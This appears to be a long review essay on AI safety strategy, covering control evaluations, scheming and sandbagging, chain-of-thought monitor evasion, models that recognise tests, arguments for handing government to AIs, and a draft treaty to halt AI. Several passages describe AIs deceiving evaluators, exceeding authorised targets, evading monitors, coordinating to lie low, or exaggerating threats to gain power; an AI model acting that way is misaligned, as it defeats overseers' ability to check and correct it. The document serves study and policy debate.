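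Researchers can check the safeguards with control evaluations, which estimate whether an AI could get past them if it tried. The roadmap considers these fairly easy to run, because they depend only on what the AI can do, not on what it wants. Poor work is harder to catch, because an AI that leaves out its best idea breaks no rule, and nobody may know the idea existed. The roadmap suggests measuring how much AIs achieve in real use as well as on tests, since a schemer might recognise a test and behave differently.

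The chance of catching a misaligned AI also depends on whether its copies share the same goals. AIs that share goals, or coordinate well, can lie low and wait for a later model with those goals. AIs with conflicting goals can't count on a later model sharing theirs, so the roadmap predicts that they will take bigger risks and be easier to catch.

### Research on a vast scale

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment if only humans did the research, but that a billion honest AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed might do it in a few years. Alexander speaks of a total effort of tens of billions of researcher-years, while Lifland estimated about a million for safety research under Plan A. Even the lower figure is far more research than people could do or read.

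Alexander would start with a smaller task. Researchers would use whatever useful work they could get from imperfectly aligned AIs to build AIs that do alignment research honestly instead of faking it. They would expand the research to full scale only after that.

Some of this work would have a clear score. If someone has already defined a failure and can measure it, an AI can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever lowers the score. Greenblatt is mostly concerned about work that has no score, where researchers have to notice a problem nobody has described or decide whether an argument about superintelligence is sound.

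The AIs also have to stay aligned while they do the equivalent of decades of human work, even though ideas that spread among them could change their goals. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt suggests starting with AIs that stay reliable over several years' worth of work and having them extend that period themselves. He guesses that getting AIs that can safely match top experts for even a month is harder than going from there to a decade.

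### Who checks the research?

If AIs produce a million researcher-years of work, people will need other AIs to tell them which parts to believe. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AIs can do this. They gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time.

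According to the roadmap, human understanding will probably become the limit on research. While people are still checking the results, smarter AIs might not produce any more research, because people would have to hold them back until they understood the work well enough to be sure it was correct. Plan A gives people years longer to catch up than a rushed handover would, but not long enough to read everything.

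Expert opinion isn't a reliable standard for judging the AIs' answers either. Greenblatt accepts in the Redwood Research essay that today's experts disagree strongly about what to do, but guesses that AIs with equally good judgement would still be good enough, because the AIs could pursue several approaches at once and settle many of the disputes by experiment.

The roadmap suggests some tests with known answers. Researchers could remove an idea from a model's knowledge, or train a model on texts that leave it out, and see whether the model rediscovers it. They could also test the model on unpublished work. A model that repeatedly found good ideas would have shown real research ability. But the tests can only use ideas that humans have already had, and the most important problems with superintelligence may be ones that nobody has thought of yet.

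### Proof, or good behaviour?

In Alexander's best case, the researchers replace today's AIs with more mathematical systems and prove that they are aligned, or at least corrigible. A proof would remove the need to rely on an AI's behaviour in tests. But mathematicians can only prove a precisely stated claim, so somebody would first have to define what it means for an AI not to undermine human control. If that definition were wrong, even a correct proof would not show that the AI was corrigible.

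Without a proof, people have to infer how an AI will behave after the handover from how it behaved before. In the roadmap, researchers first rule out scheming and anything else that would make tests misleading, then build good tests, and then improve the AI until it passes them. They also keep some tests out of training, because an AI can learn to pass a particular test without becoming better in general.

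Scheming is hard to rule out because a scheming AI would try not to get caught. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, researchers could instead study a model they have trained to behave as they imagine a schemer would, or one with a simpler two-faced habit. One such model expressed conservative political views only when it was confident that it was talking to a conservative user. A method that works on these models might also work on a real schemer. But according to the roadmap, trained-in scheming may be so unlike scheming that arises naturally that almost nothing learned from one applies to the other.

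Even an honest AI may behave differently once it has real power. Greenblatt assumes ordinary changes in circumstances won't make good tests badly misleading, as long as nobody has tampered with the AI and it isn't scheming. He also accepts there will be a massive difference between the tests and actual deference. For example, an AI that had behaved well in every simulated missile launch would still be controlling real missiles for the first time after the handover.

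Test results have also become harder to interpret. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and the newer Astra model 0%. However, Transformer, an AI news site, reports that Astra often recognises when it is being evaluated. Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, concluded that this made its own tests of limited use.

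Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade the monitors that read this reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, and the company found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. Astra was also less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions in tests, but people are less able to find out why. Plan A predicts that ending the race would remove the pressure to build models with unreadable reasoning, which is one of the stronger arguments for slowing down before attempting a handover.

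### Deciding on incomplete evidence

Companies already face a smaller version of the 2040 decision when they choose how much of their research to leave to AIs. Zvi reports that in early November Anthropic said it would probably be unsafe to let Claude develop successive frontier models by itself, with nobody properly supervising or understanding the work. Amodei later repeated this and added that even alignment research by AIs needs caution, since people may not be able to trust the results. Apollo Research also warned about the risks of a handover when it called for reports on automated AI research.

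Anthropic's statement concerns current conditions, so it doesn't rule out a handover after years of further research. But it suggests that the evidence would have to improve a great deal before the company trusted a model with nuclear weapons, since it won't let its model design a successor unsupervised today.

The decision would also depend on who reads the evidence. Algorism, in a largely admiring essay on Plan A, argues that the plan's weakest part is human conduct rather than technology. By 2040, the leaders and companies in the scenario would have spent more than ten years preparing for a handover, and many would want to believe the AIs were ready. The scenario does consider a branch in which people approve flawed safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a system is safe.

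Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a global halt, expects this kind of failure. In comments that Zvi collects, Soares argues that humans who work with AIs on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is likely to be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. But he thinks Plan A could still help if its research produced warning signs clear enough to persuade world leaders to stop.

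Plan A allows for this in principle, since its pause has no fixed end. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even if governments adopted the plan, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

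## Why would anyone choose to hand over control?

Most defenders of handover accept that it is dangerous, but think leaving humans in charge of very powerful AI is dangerous too. Alexander makes the most widely discussed case for handover in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, a reply to critics who had grouped people like him with those who want AI to replace humanity.

Alexander distinguishes successionists, who think AIs should take over even if they kill humans or override human interests, from handoverists, who put human interests first but think aligned AIs in control might serve them well. He calls the first view very bad and finds the second plausible. He still considers an international pause the best plan, according to Zvi's post *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, though he doubts it will happen.

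He starts from a liberal idea of the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, cities would use robots, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. Someone who thinks a state should express the life of its people would disagree, because they care about who governs, not just how well.

### Alexander's five versions

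Alexander describes five kinds of handover, from weakest to strongest. The weakest, "Kemalist AI", concerns the army. Once AI has replaced the soldiers and workers who might refuse to support a coup, a president who commands the robot soldiers can stage one at any time. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve each order, they can divide power among themselves. Alexander can imagine a system in which 51% of voters sign every order with private cryptographic keys, but doubts that anyone would build it. He would therefore make the robot soldiers loyal to democracy itself.

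He admits that this is a handover, since the government would ultimately depend on what AIs believe. But governments already depend on what their soldiers believe, and he thinks the main difference is that depending on AIs would be more final.

The name seems to refer to Turkey, where the army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Soldiers who guard a constitution also have to interpret it, and the Turkish generals interpreted theirs in their own favour. Alexander also doesn't consider the options between three officials and the whole electorate. Orders could require the consent of several hundred legislators and judges, who would find it much harder to plot in secret, although they might be too slow in a war.

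In "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president. Alexander imagines an election in which JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez face a perfectly aligned Claude 10. The AI can't lie, wants only to serve, consults others where it is weak, and has policy views closer to the voter's own than any rival's. He expects readers to insist that it has a hidden flaw, and asks them to suppose it doesn't. Anyone who still votes for a human must care about having a human president for its own sake.

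The example is a good test of values, but it assumes voters know all this without explaining how they could. It is also a milder handover than the robot army in one respect, because voters could remove President Claude at the next election, while nobody could easily dismiss the soldiers.

Alexander's "Parliament of Angels" gives each citizen an AI representative, which they train by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a favourite pundit and the points on which they differ. The AI then votes as the citizen would if they were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating, and the citizen can overrule it on any issue. Alexander wants to avoid the faults of both representative democracy, where politicians may be corrupt or out of touch, and direct democracy, where voters don't have time to read the bills. He jokes about a Californian "End Homelessness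 Act" that spends one cent on homelessness and hides $10 billion for a special interest at the bottom. An AI would read the whole bill, but critics of personal AIs have pointed out that rich organisations could afford better ones.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists "Night Watchman" as the fourth version. Political philosophers use that name for a minimal state, which protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves the rest to them. Parekh dislikes the idea of one or two AIs running things and would prefer billions of AIs working for eight billion people.

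Alexander calls the strongest version of handing over control "God". In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Teslo (2026) quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. They could simply ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version, but isn't certain of having understood him. More detailed instructions to a fully aligned AI would help only if the people writing them knew something about human interests that the AI didn't.

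His preference therefore depends on the AI being perfectly aligned. Someone could agree with him and still refuse to give a real AI anything beyond the Night Watchman's duties.

### Would AIs govern better?

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further than Alexander and argues that people should aim for handover. The essay gives three reasons. AIs could be more virtuous than people, because evolution shaped humans with no regard for morality, whereas developers can try to make an AI as honest or compassionate as they like. AIs could also become much more intelligent than people, and they could act in time when a threat develops too fast for any human to decide what to do.

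The claims about AI's speed and intelligence are easier to accept, because AI is already far faster than people at many tasks and keeps improving. There is less evidence that it is virtuous. Bentham's Bulldog says AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people, and would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. But a chatbot has little to gain from being nasty, so its behavior may not show how it would act if it faced a president's temptations.

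Bentham's Bulldog accepts that nobody should hand over control yet. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and they should be good at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge. They should also have run something smaller well, such as a company, and then advised humans on high-stakes decisions for a time before making such decisions themselves.

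### Promises that rivals can't keep

Even people who doubt that AIs would govern better might want them to enforce agreements. Kokotajlo gives the example of the United States and China promising to respect each other's sovereignty forever. Both would gain by avoiding an endless race to build robots, weapons of mass destruction and AIs that can persuade anyone of anything. But neither can trust the other's leaders to keep the promise, let alone their successors.

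Suppose two countries have agreed not to arm. Each scores 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country then does better by arming, whatever its rival does, so both arm and score 1. Now suppose an AI catches 90% of violations and takes 2 points from any country it catches. A violator therefore loses 1.8 points on average. Arming alone now scores 2.2, which is less than the 3 for keeping the deal. Arming against a rival that has also armed scores −0.8, which is less than the 0 for keeping the deal. Both countries now do better by keeping it.

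The AI can do this only if neither government can switch it off or retrain it when the penalty falls due, so both governments have to trust it and need to know what they are trusting. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might be more believable than people because others could inspect their source code. A reader replied that this idea comes from an earlier era of AI. Developers train current models instead of writing them line by line, and the models can't interpret their own weights any more than people can read their own neurons. Two governments could supervise the training together, which would make secret loyalties harder to plant, but neither could read the AI's intentions directly.

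### Weapons, war and urgency

A commenter on Kokotajlo's draft offered a longer-term reason to hand over control. Weapons keep getting more powerful, so each mistake does more damage and is harder to recover from. The commenter thought another few hundred years of human control would probably end in annihilation through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other weapon.

Small annual risks add up. If humans have a 0.5% chance of destroying civilisation each year, the chance that they do so within 300 years is about 78%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 26%. Nobody knows the true annual figure, and it could rise as knowledge spreads and smaller groups become able to build weapons that could destroy civilisation.

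This is a reason to hand over control eventually, but only a weak reason to hurry. At a risk of 0.5% a year, waiting ten more years adds about a 5% chance of catastrophe. The wait is worthwhile if testing during that time would reduce the danger of a bad handover by more than that. This is also a stronger reason to give AIs control over weapons than over schools or taxes.

Kokotajlo's emergency argument is about much shorter periods. If a race to superintelligence were close to causing a third world war, leaders might decide their best chance was to let AIs run research, diplomacy and military strategy. They might know the AIs could betray them, but be unable to benefit from the AIs' decisions without giving the AIs power. A hospital faces a smaller version of this choice, because an AI that is allowed to treat patients is also able to kill them.

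If leaders put the chance of catastrophic war at 40%, and the chance that their AIs are scheming at 20%, handing over control looks safer, provided that honest AIs could prevent the war. But by then the leaders may be getting their estimate of the war risk from the same AIs, and scheming AIs would have a reason to exaggerate it. Leaders could reduce this danger by deciding beforehand what counts as an emergency and who, apart from the AIs, has to confirm it.

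### Delegating to keep up

Organisations may also hand over control to stay competitive. Redwood Research argues that as AIs become more capable, it will be harder to compete without deferring to them on more and more decisions. The OpenAI employee who posts as roon claims that embracing machines has been the best single predictor of any organisation's success for several decades. Roon thinks that organisations end up giving more of themselves to the technology, whatever their original goals.

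Roon offers no data for this bold claim. People also tend to remember the companies that succeeded by adopting computers and forget the ones that spent a fortune on software that never worked. But it is hard to deny the weaker claim that an organisation will lose ground if it refuses a much better decision-maker.

Competition might lead people to hand over control whether or not doing so would be good. Teslo describes someone at a large AI company who said that rule by an AI was "not my preferred outcome". This person saw no other option once superintelligence existed, thought it could no longer be stopped, and still considered handover much better than everyone dying. Such a person would presumably welcome an agreement that let all the competitors delegate less to AI, if they believed one was possible.

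### Whose values would the AIs apply?

An AI that governs in people's interests needs an account of what those interests are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, proposed one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further in one another's company. It would act only where these wishes agreed.

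Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that understands him gives him box B. Nearly everyone would call this helping him, because he asked for box A only to get the diamond.

Other cases have no such answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there are many ways to idealise a person, which can lead to different results, and that there may be no fact about which is correct. Suppose a keen hiker must choose whether a distant planet stays wild or becomes home to a billion happy people, and wants it to stay wild.

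One way to idealise the hiker is to supply every relevant fact, including what those billion lives would be like, without changing the hiker's character. The hiker still chooses the wilderness, because loving it never depended on a factual mistake. Another way is to give the hiker a thousand years to study ethics. Early on, the hiker reads a brilliant essay arguing that a wilderness nobody visits is good for no one, and after centuries of further thought chooses the billion people. The informed hiker could object that the hiker who studied ethics was talked out of something precious, and the latter could reply that the informed hiker never examined it properly.

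Asking the real hiker to pick a method may not help, since the answer could depend on whether the hiker has read the essay yet. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes an AI with this problem. Its user prefers one option, and the AI offers to lock it in, but guesses that on reflection the user would want to read a certain essay first. The user immediately worries about manipulation. Even an honest AI partly decides what its user ends up wanting when it recommends the essay.

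Bentham's Bulldog would rather have AIs look for the right moral answers than preserve what people happen to value now. If there are no right answers, the AIs should act like a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. In one example, half of people become totalists, who want as much total welfare as possible. Another 30% adopt person-affecting views, on which creating additional happy people is not in itself an improvement. The remaining 20% think that adding a person is good only if that person's welfare is above some critical level.

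With the threshold at 10, totalists and critical-level theorists would rank the following two new colonies differently. The first has 1,000 people with a welfare of 5 each. Totalists value it at 5,000, but critical-level theorists value it at −5,000 because each person is 5 below the threshold. The second has 200 people with a welfare of 20 each, which is worth 4,000 to totalists and 2,000 to critical-level theorists. If the parliament chooses the second colony, totalists lose a fifth of the value they see in the first, and critical-level theorists get a good result instead of a terrible one. The person-affecting members might not mind either way and could trade their votes for something else.

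Bargains like this could make a handover acceptable to people who disagree deeply about ethics. But the allocation of seats in the parliament still depends on what people would believe after "ideal reflection", and the hiker would vote differently depending on the method of reflection.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible one, and a world that humans muddle through less than a tenth of that. If so, keeping humans in charge would waste over 99% of what the future could be worth. Both guesses assume that value can keep growing with the resources of space. Bentham's Bulldog also expects that humans would probably refuse to fill the universe with vast numbers of barely happy people even if they learned they ought to, and counts this in favour of handing over control, though many readers will count it against. A possible middle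 course is to let existing human values govern the nearby region of space and let the AIs' moral conclusions govern the distant parts.

### A limited and reversible handover

AIs may not need a complete theory of human values to get civilisation through a dangerous period. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes a handover with minimal goals and conservative means. The AIs would deal with urgent dangers and leave projects such as expanding into space until they understood people better. They would learn about human values by interviewing people, even though simulating them or reasoning from scans of their brains might be more efficient.

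Both limits exist because the AIs' alignment may fail in unfamiliar situations or at higher capability levels. The AIs should therefore avoid extreme methods. They also have to postpone grander goals, because understanding human values well enough to pursue them would probably take more technology and intelligence than cautious methods allow.

Progress might slow down within weeks of such a handover. AIs that shared human values would worry about the pace of progress, as their human predecessors did, but they might be better at negotiating a slowdown with rivals. Misaligned AIs would also have some reason to worry, because their successors might not share their goals, but they would need to improve quickly to disempower humans before anyone caught them.

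The AIs might later return decisions to humans, which is called handback. One reason could be security, since a thief who steals a model's weights can run copies of it to study how it will respond, which is much harder to do with a human leader. According to the essay, handback is likely enough that people should keep their decision-making institutions intact in the meantime.

### Would humans still be able to take over?

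One reader objected that keeping the institutions isn't enough, because the people in them could lose their competence. During the handover, humans would mostly answer questions and review proposals. A finance minister who reviews an AI's budget every year learns to comment on budgets, but gets no practice at drafting one, choosing what to cut, or seeing it through a crisis. People can judge difficult work largely because they have done similar work. AIs would probably also take over the hardest decisions first, which teach people the most.

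People might not notice the loss. The minister's comments could sound expert for years, and if the AIs did well, there would be no failure to expose the problem. Paying humans to stay in practice would seem increasingly wasteful. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who had never done a speedrun of the video game Pokémon Blue but set a new record for a computer-assisted one by prompting Claude for a couple of days. Someone who saw only the record couldn't tell how little the friend had practised.

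The damage depends partly on how long the handover lasts. A handover of a few months would do little. But if a tenth of experienced officials retire each year and their replacements only ever review AI proposals, fewer than half of the experienced officials remain after seven years, and about 12% after twenty.

Over a longer period, governments could deliberately keep people in practice. Airline pilots train for emergencies in simulators even though autopilots do most of the flying, and ministers could do the same with invented crises. AIs could set the exercises and be excellent teachers. Humans could also run every part of some real regions or departments, accepting worse results in order to stay able to govern. A society as rich as the one in *AI 2040* would lose little by doing this, but a country in a close race would be tempted to stop.

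Taking back control might also require less skill than the objection assumes. Humans would still have AI advisers, so they would mainly need to set goals, compare advice from different sources and refuse bad proposals. But if they couldn't do those things without the AIs that had just been governing them, they would have regained control only formally. They could test this beforehand by running one area of policy without those AIs for a few months, while they could still recover from mistakes.

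## What would a coordinated global halt involve?

A global halt would stop anyone from building more capable AI but leave existing systems running. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters could keep using it, though its maker might not release a better one for decades. Since the halt would come before anyone built a superintelligence, people would not have to take decisions back from one.

The most detailed proposal for such a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary on almost every one. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping.

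### What the draft treaty would ban

The treaty would limit the compute used to train a model. Runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a company would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and could use only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. Anyone can download many of these, so nobody could recall them. Under the halt, people could keep running them but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

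Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a rough substitute and set the limit low. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general. Self-driving cars and medical technology could get exemptions from the compute limit.

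Like Plan A, the treaty depends on finding the world's chips. Within 120 days, owners would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) and keep it at a monitored site. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored group of chips wouldn't be much use for illegal training.

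Inspectors would then check that the monitored chips were running old models and not training new ones. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does, so connecting them with slow cables would make large-scale training impractical. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The treaty also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

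A country suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. An inspection could follow, then sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved, even in countries that never signed, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

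The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions, since they run the treaty's council and each has a veto.

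The veto would also let the two countries best able to cheat block inspections on their own soil, because inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consent. If one did, the other would have to rely on its spies.

### A compute cap and Plan S

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had earlier proposed a ban on developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute. Systems below the cap would stay legal. Countries would negotiate an international agency to enforce the cap. They would also protect whistleblowers, test emergency plans and promise to avoid an arms race. A collaborator who posted the treaty online invited others to describe the compute limits in more detail, and Scher and colleagues have since supplied one set of numbers.

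On the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Miotti, who now runs the nonprofit Control AI, argued for a ban on AI that can outsmart and overpower humans. This describes the danger more directly than a compute cap does, but inspectors can't test a model before it exists, whereas they can count chips before training starts.

Plan S, the AI Futures Project's version of a halt, aims to nearly stop frontier AI research worldwide by 2030. The United States and China would station auditors in each other's AI projects, track every advanced chip and log what the data centres do. Existing models would keep running. The plan needs to cover every advanced chip factory and about 99% of the world's AI compute. It would also ban research on algorithms, in the hope that computer scientists will come to see such work the way biologists see human cloning.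 Progress would then be at least ten times slower.

Scher and colleagues want a treaty that could last for decades. Lifland prefers Plan A, but his favorite version of Plan S would halt progress for at least three to five years, then move slowly towards AI as good as top experts and eventually towards superintelligence. His group thinks the deal could plausibly collapse within ten years.

Some people would instead wait for smarter humans to work on alignment. One reader of *AI 2040* expects that genetically engineering embryos for intelligence will work within a couple of decades. The children would need perhaps another 25 years to become researchers, so a halt that waited for them would last about 45 years.

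### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

A long halt can't rely only on watching large data centres, because better algorithms let people train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year.

Even a slower fall would defeat a data-centre ban in the end. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁸ operations to train today, a made-up figure, and that the requirement halves every year. Thirty halvings divide it by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, which leaves roughly 10¹⁹ operations. Sixteen H100s could do that in ten minutes. Slower rates give very different results:

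| Compute needed halves every | Total cut over 30 years | Training time on 16 H100s after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 1 billion times | 10 minutes |
| 2 years | About 33,000 times | 7 months |
| 5 years | 64 times | 310 years |
| 10 years | 8 times | 2,500 years |

A research ban could therefore be very useful even if some people broke it. If it stretched the halving time from one year to five, the dangerous system would still need a large data centre after thirty years, which inspectors could find.

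The table assumes steady progress, but progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. That is nearly three halvings, so at the five-year rate, one such discovery would shorten the halt by about 14 years. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start, and inspectors would have little warning of it.

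Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. If the price of compute halved every three years, computing power equal to 16 H100 chips, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $500 thirty years later. Governments would then have to monitor home computers or let anyone own what the treaty now counts as a data centre. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. This is why they also want to stop research into better AI chips. Such chips would also use less electricity, making secret data centres easier to hide.

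### Plan A* and dismantling the chip industry

Someone who worked on *AI 2040*, but would prefer a longer delay, has suggested a variant of Plan A called "Plan A*". It keeps much of Plan A but heavily restricts the supply of compute instead of building huge numbers of data centres. Algorithms would still improve, though more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The proposer thinks this alone could often provide a delay of 15 to 30 years. Davidson proposes a similar alternative to Plan A, which would stop chip production and let algorithms improve slowly.

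Plan A* avoids having to decide which ideas are illegal, but the chip limits would have to keep tightening. Suppose compute is so scarce that the number of operations the imaginary system needs halves only every three years. After thirty years, it would need about 10²⁵ operations. Sixteen H100s would still take about twenty years to perform them, but 1,600 could do it in ten weeks. Scher and colleagues aren't sure inspectors could find a cluster of 1,600.

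A more drastic option is to destroy many of the chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough, and because people would lose the use of existing AI.

One of *AI 2040*'s writers thought dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about chips that a government had already hidden. A secret project with 100,000 H100s would take about three years to do 10²⁸ operations, but could get the same result in four months if it had meanwhile made its algorithms ten times more efficient. A project that size would be far behind the public ones under Plan A, but could be far ahead of everyone if the rest of the world had destroyed its chips.

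### Objections to enforcement

Smaller groups of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues say sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They still set the limit at 16 chips, and expect sales records, informants and police searches to uncover many of the smaller groups.

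People are even harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could keep track of a group that small. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The treaty proposal acknowledges that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

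The precedents for enforcement aren't very encouraging. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built weapons, and North Korea left and built them despite sanctions. If supporters of a halt are right about superintelligence, a halt would have to prevent every failure of this kind. Scher and colleagues also point to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but the United States and China have them, so a threat to bomb either country's data centres is much less believable.

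Supporters can reply that neither government should want to cheat if it believes superintelligence would kill its own people too. That belief is the treaty's best protection, but only if leaders hold it firmly and expect their successors to hold it. A leader who thought the risk was 2%, and that winning would mean permanent dominance, might well cheat.

### Restricting research and losing its benefits

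Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They defend restricting AI research because better algorithms would otherwise keep improving AI, however well inspectors controlled the chips. Such restrictions have precedents. A 1946 American law made information about atomic weapon design secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1975, biologists agreed among themselves not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

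However, an atomic bomb needs rare materials and genetic experiments need a laboratory, while someone can test a small AI idea on a rented computer. It is also hard to say where the ban begins. A chemist would be allowed to train a model to predict how drugs behave, but if the chemist's method for learning from little data also works for language models, publishing it may be illegal. The treaty would have officials rule on such cases, probably many of them, and give researchers a confidential way to report accidental discoveries.

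Miotti later called for a ban, and a writer in the online magazine Persuasion replied that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for example by designing vaccines against new viruses, including ones people create with AI. AI might also help with climate change, asteroids or the collapse of food supplies. A ban would give up these tools to avoid a danger the writer considers science fiction.

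The treaty would allow AI built specifically to design vaccines, but not the more capable general models that might do it best, and its drafters accept that this is a drawback. Suppose those models would prevent 5% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A thirty-year halt would then result in 90 million deaths that the models could have prevented. A 10% chance of AI killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. With these invented numbers, the halt is worth it if it removes most of the risk, but not if it removes only a tenth.

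The writer in Persuasion would object to the 10% on the grounds that no system can improve itself forever, since nearly every real process reaches a limit. AI probably has a limit too, but it could be far above human ability, and the danger depends on where it is. The writer also argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity on which machines could overtake people. The treaty doesn't assume that it is, because it defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

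A government could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence.

### Would shutting AI down later be easier?

If governments keep building AI and stop only when they see clear danger, they might miss the right moment, because nobody can reliably say in advance when a model will become dangerous. Chips would also have spread more widely by then, and governments might have built secret data centres.

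A coordinated halt would also require controls on existing models. The draft treaty mostly restricts training, which made sense while existing models couldn't do much to help build superintelligence. In August 2025, the draft said this was still the case, but warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to check what people used it for. That is much harder than checking whether a data centre is training a new model. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a treaty signed today would probably need these stricter checks.

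Paul Christiano's second 2026 Hinton Lecture describes how an AI takeover could unfold and explains why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to be head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He says AIs could have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. He defines a takeover as a situation in which even a president who wanted to stop the AIs would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military.

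This is a reason to act early rather than rely on a late shutdown. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and puts it at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, while it develops the security and institutions it would need to slow down more sharply later. His slowdown would prepare for a possible halt, whereas the treaty would begin the halt as soon as governments agree to it.

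### Stopping without an agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Some people think companies and countries should stop anyway. In their view, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals don't, its employees should quit even if they work on safety, and a worried country should restrict AI without waiting for others. Alexander calls this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argues against it in his essay *Against SURA*.

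Alexander doubts there will be an international pause, so he expects that in many of the futures that turn out well, companies build superintelligence without a deal and manage to align it. This is more likely if the people building it care about alignment. If those people quit, they leave the work to people who care less.

Zvi thinks Alexander's strongest point is that many of the good futures may come without a deal. He accepts this, and agrees that SURA would make those futures less likely if everyone followed it completely. But he doesn't think this means one more resignation does harm. People who quit and explain why make others take the danger seriously, which could help to get a deal and to make companies more careful without one. Zvi also thinks it is a bad excuse for helping to build a dangerous system to say that someone else would build it anyway.

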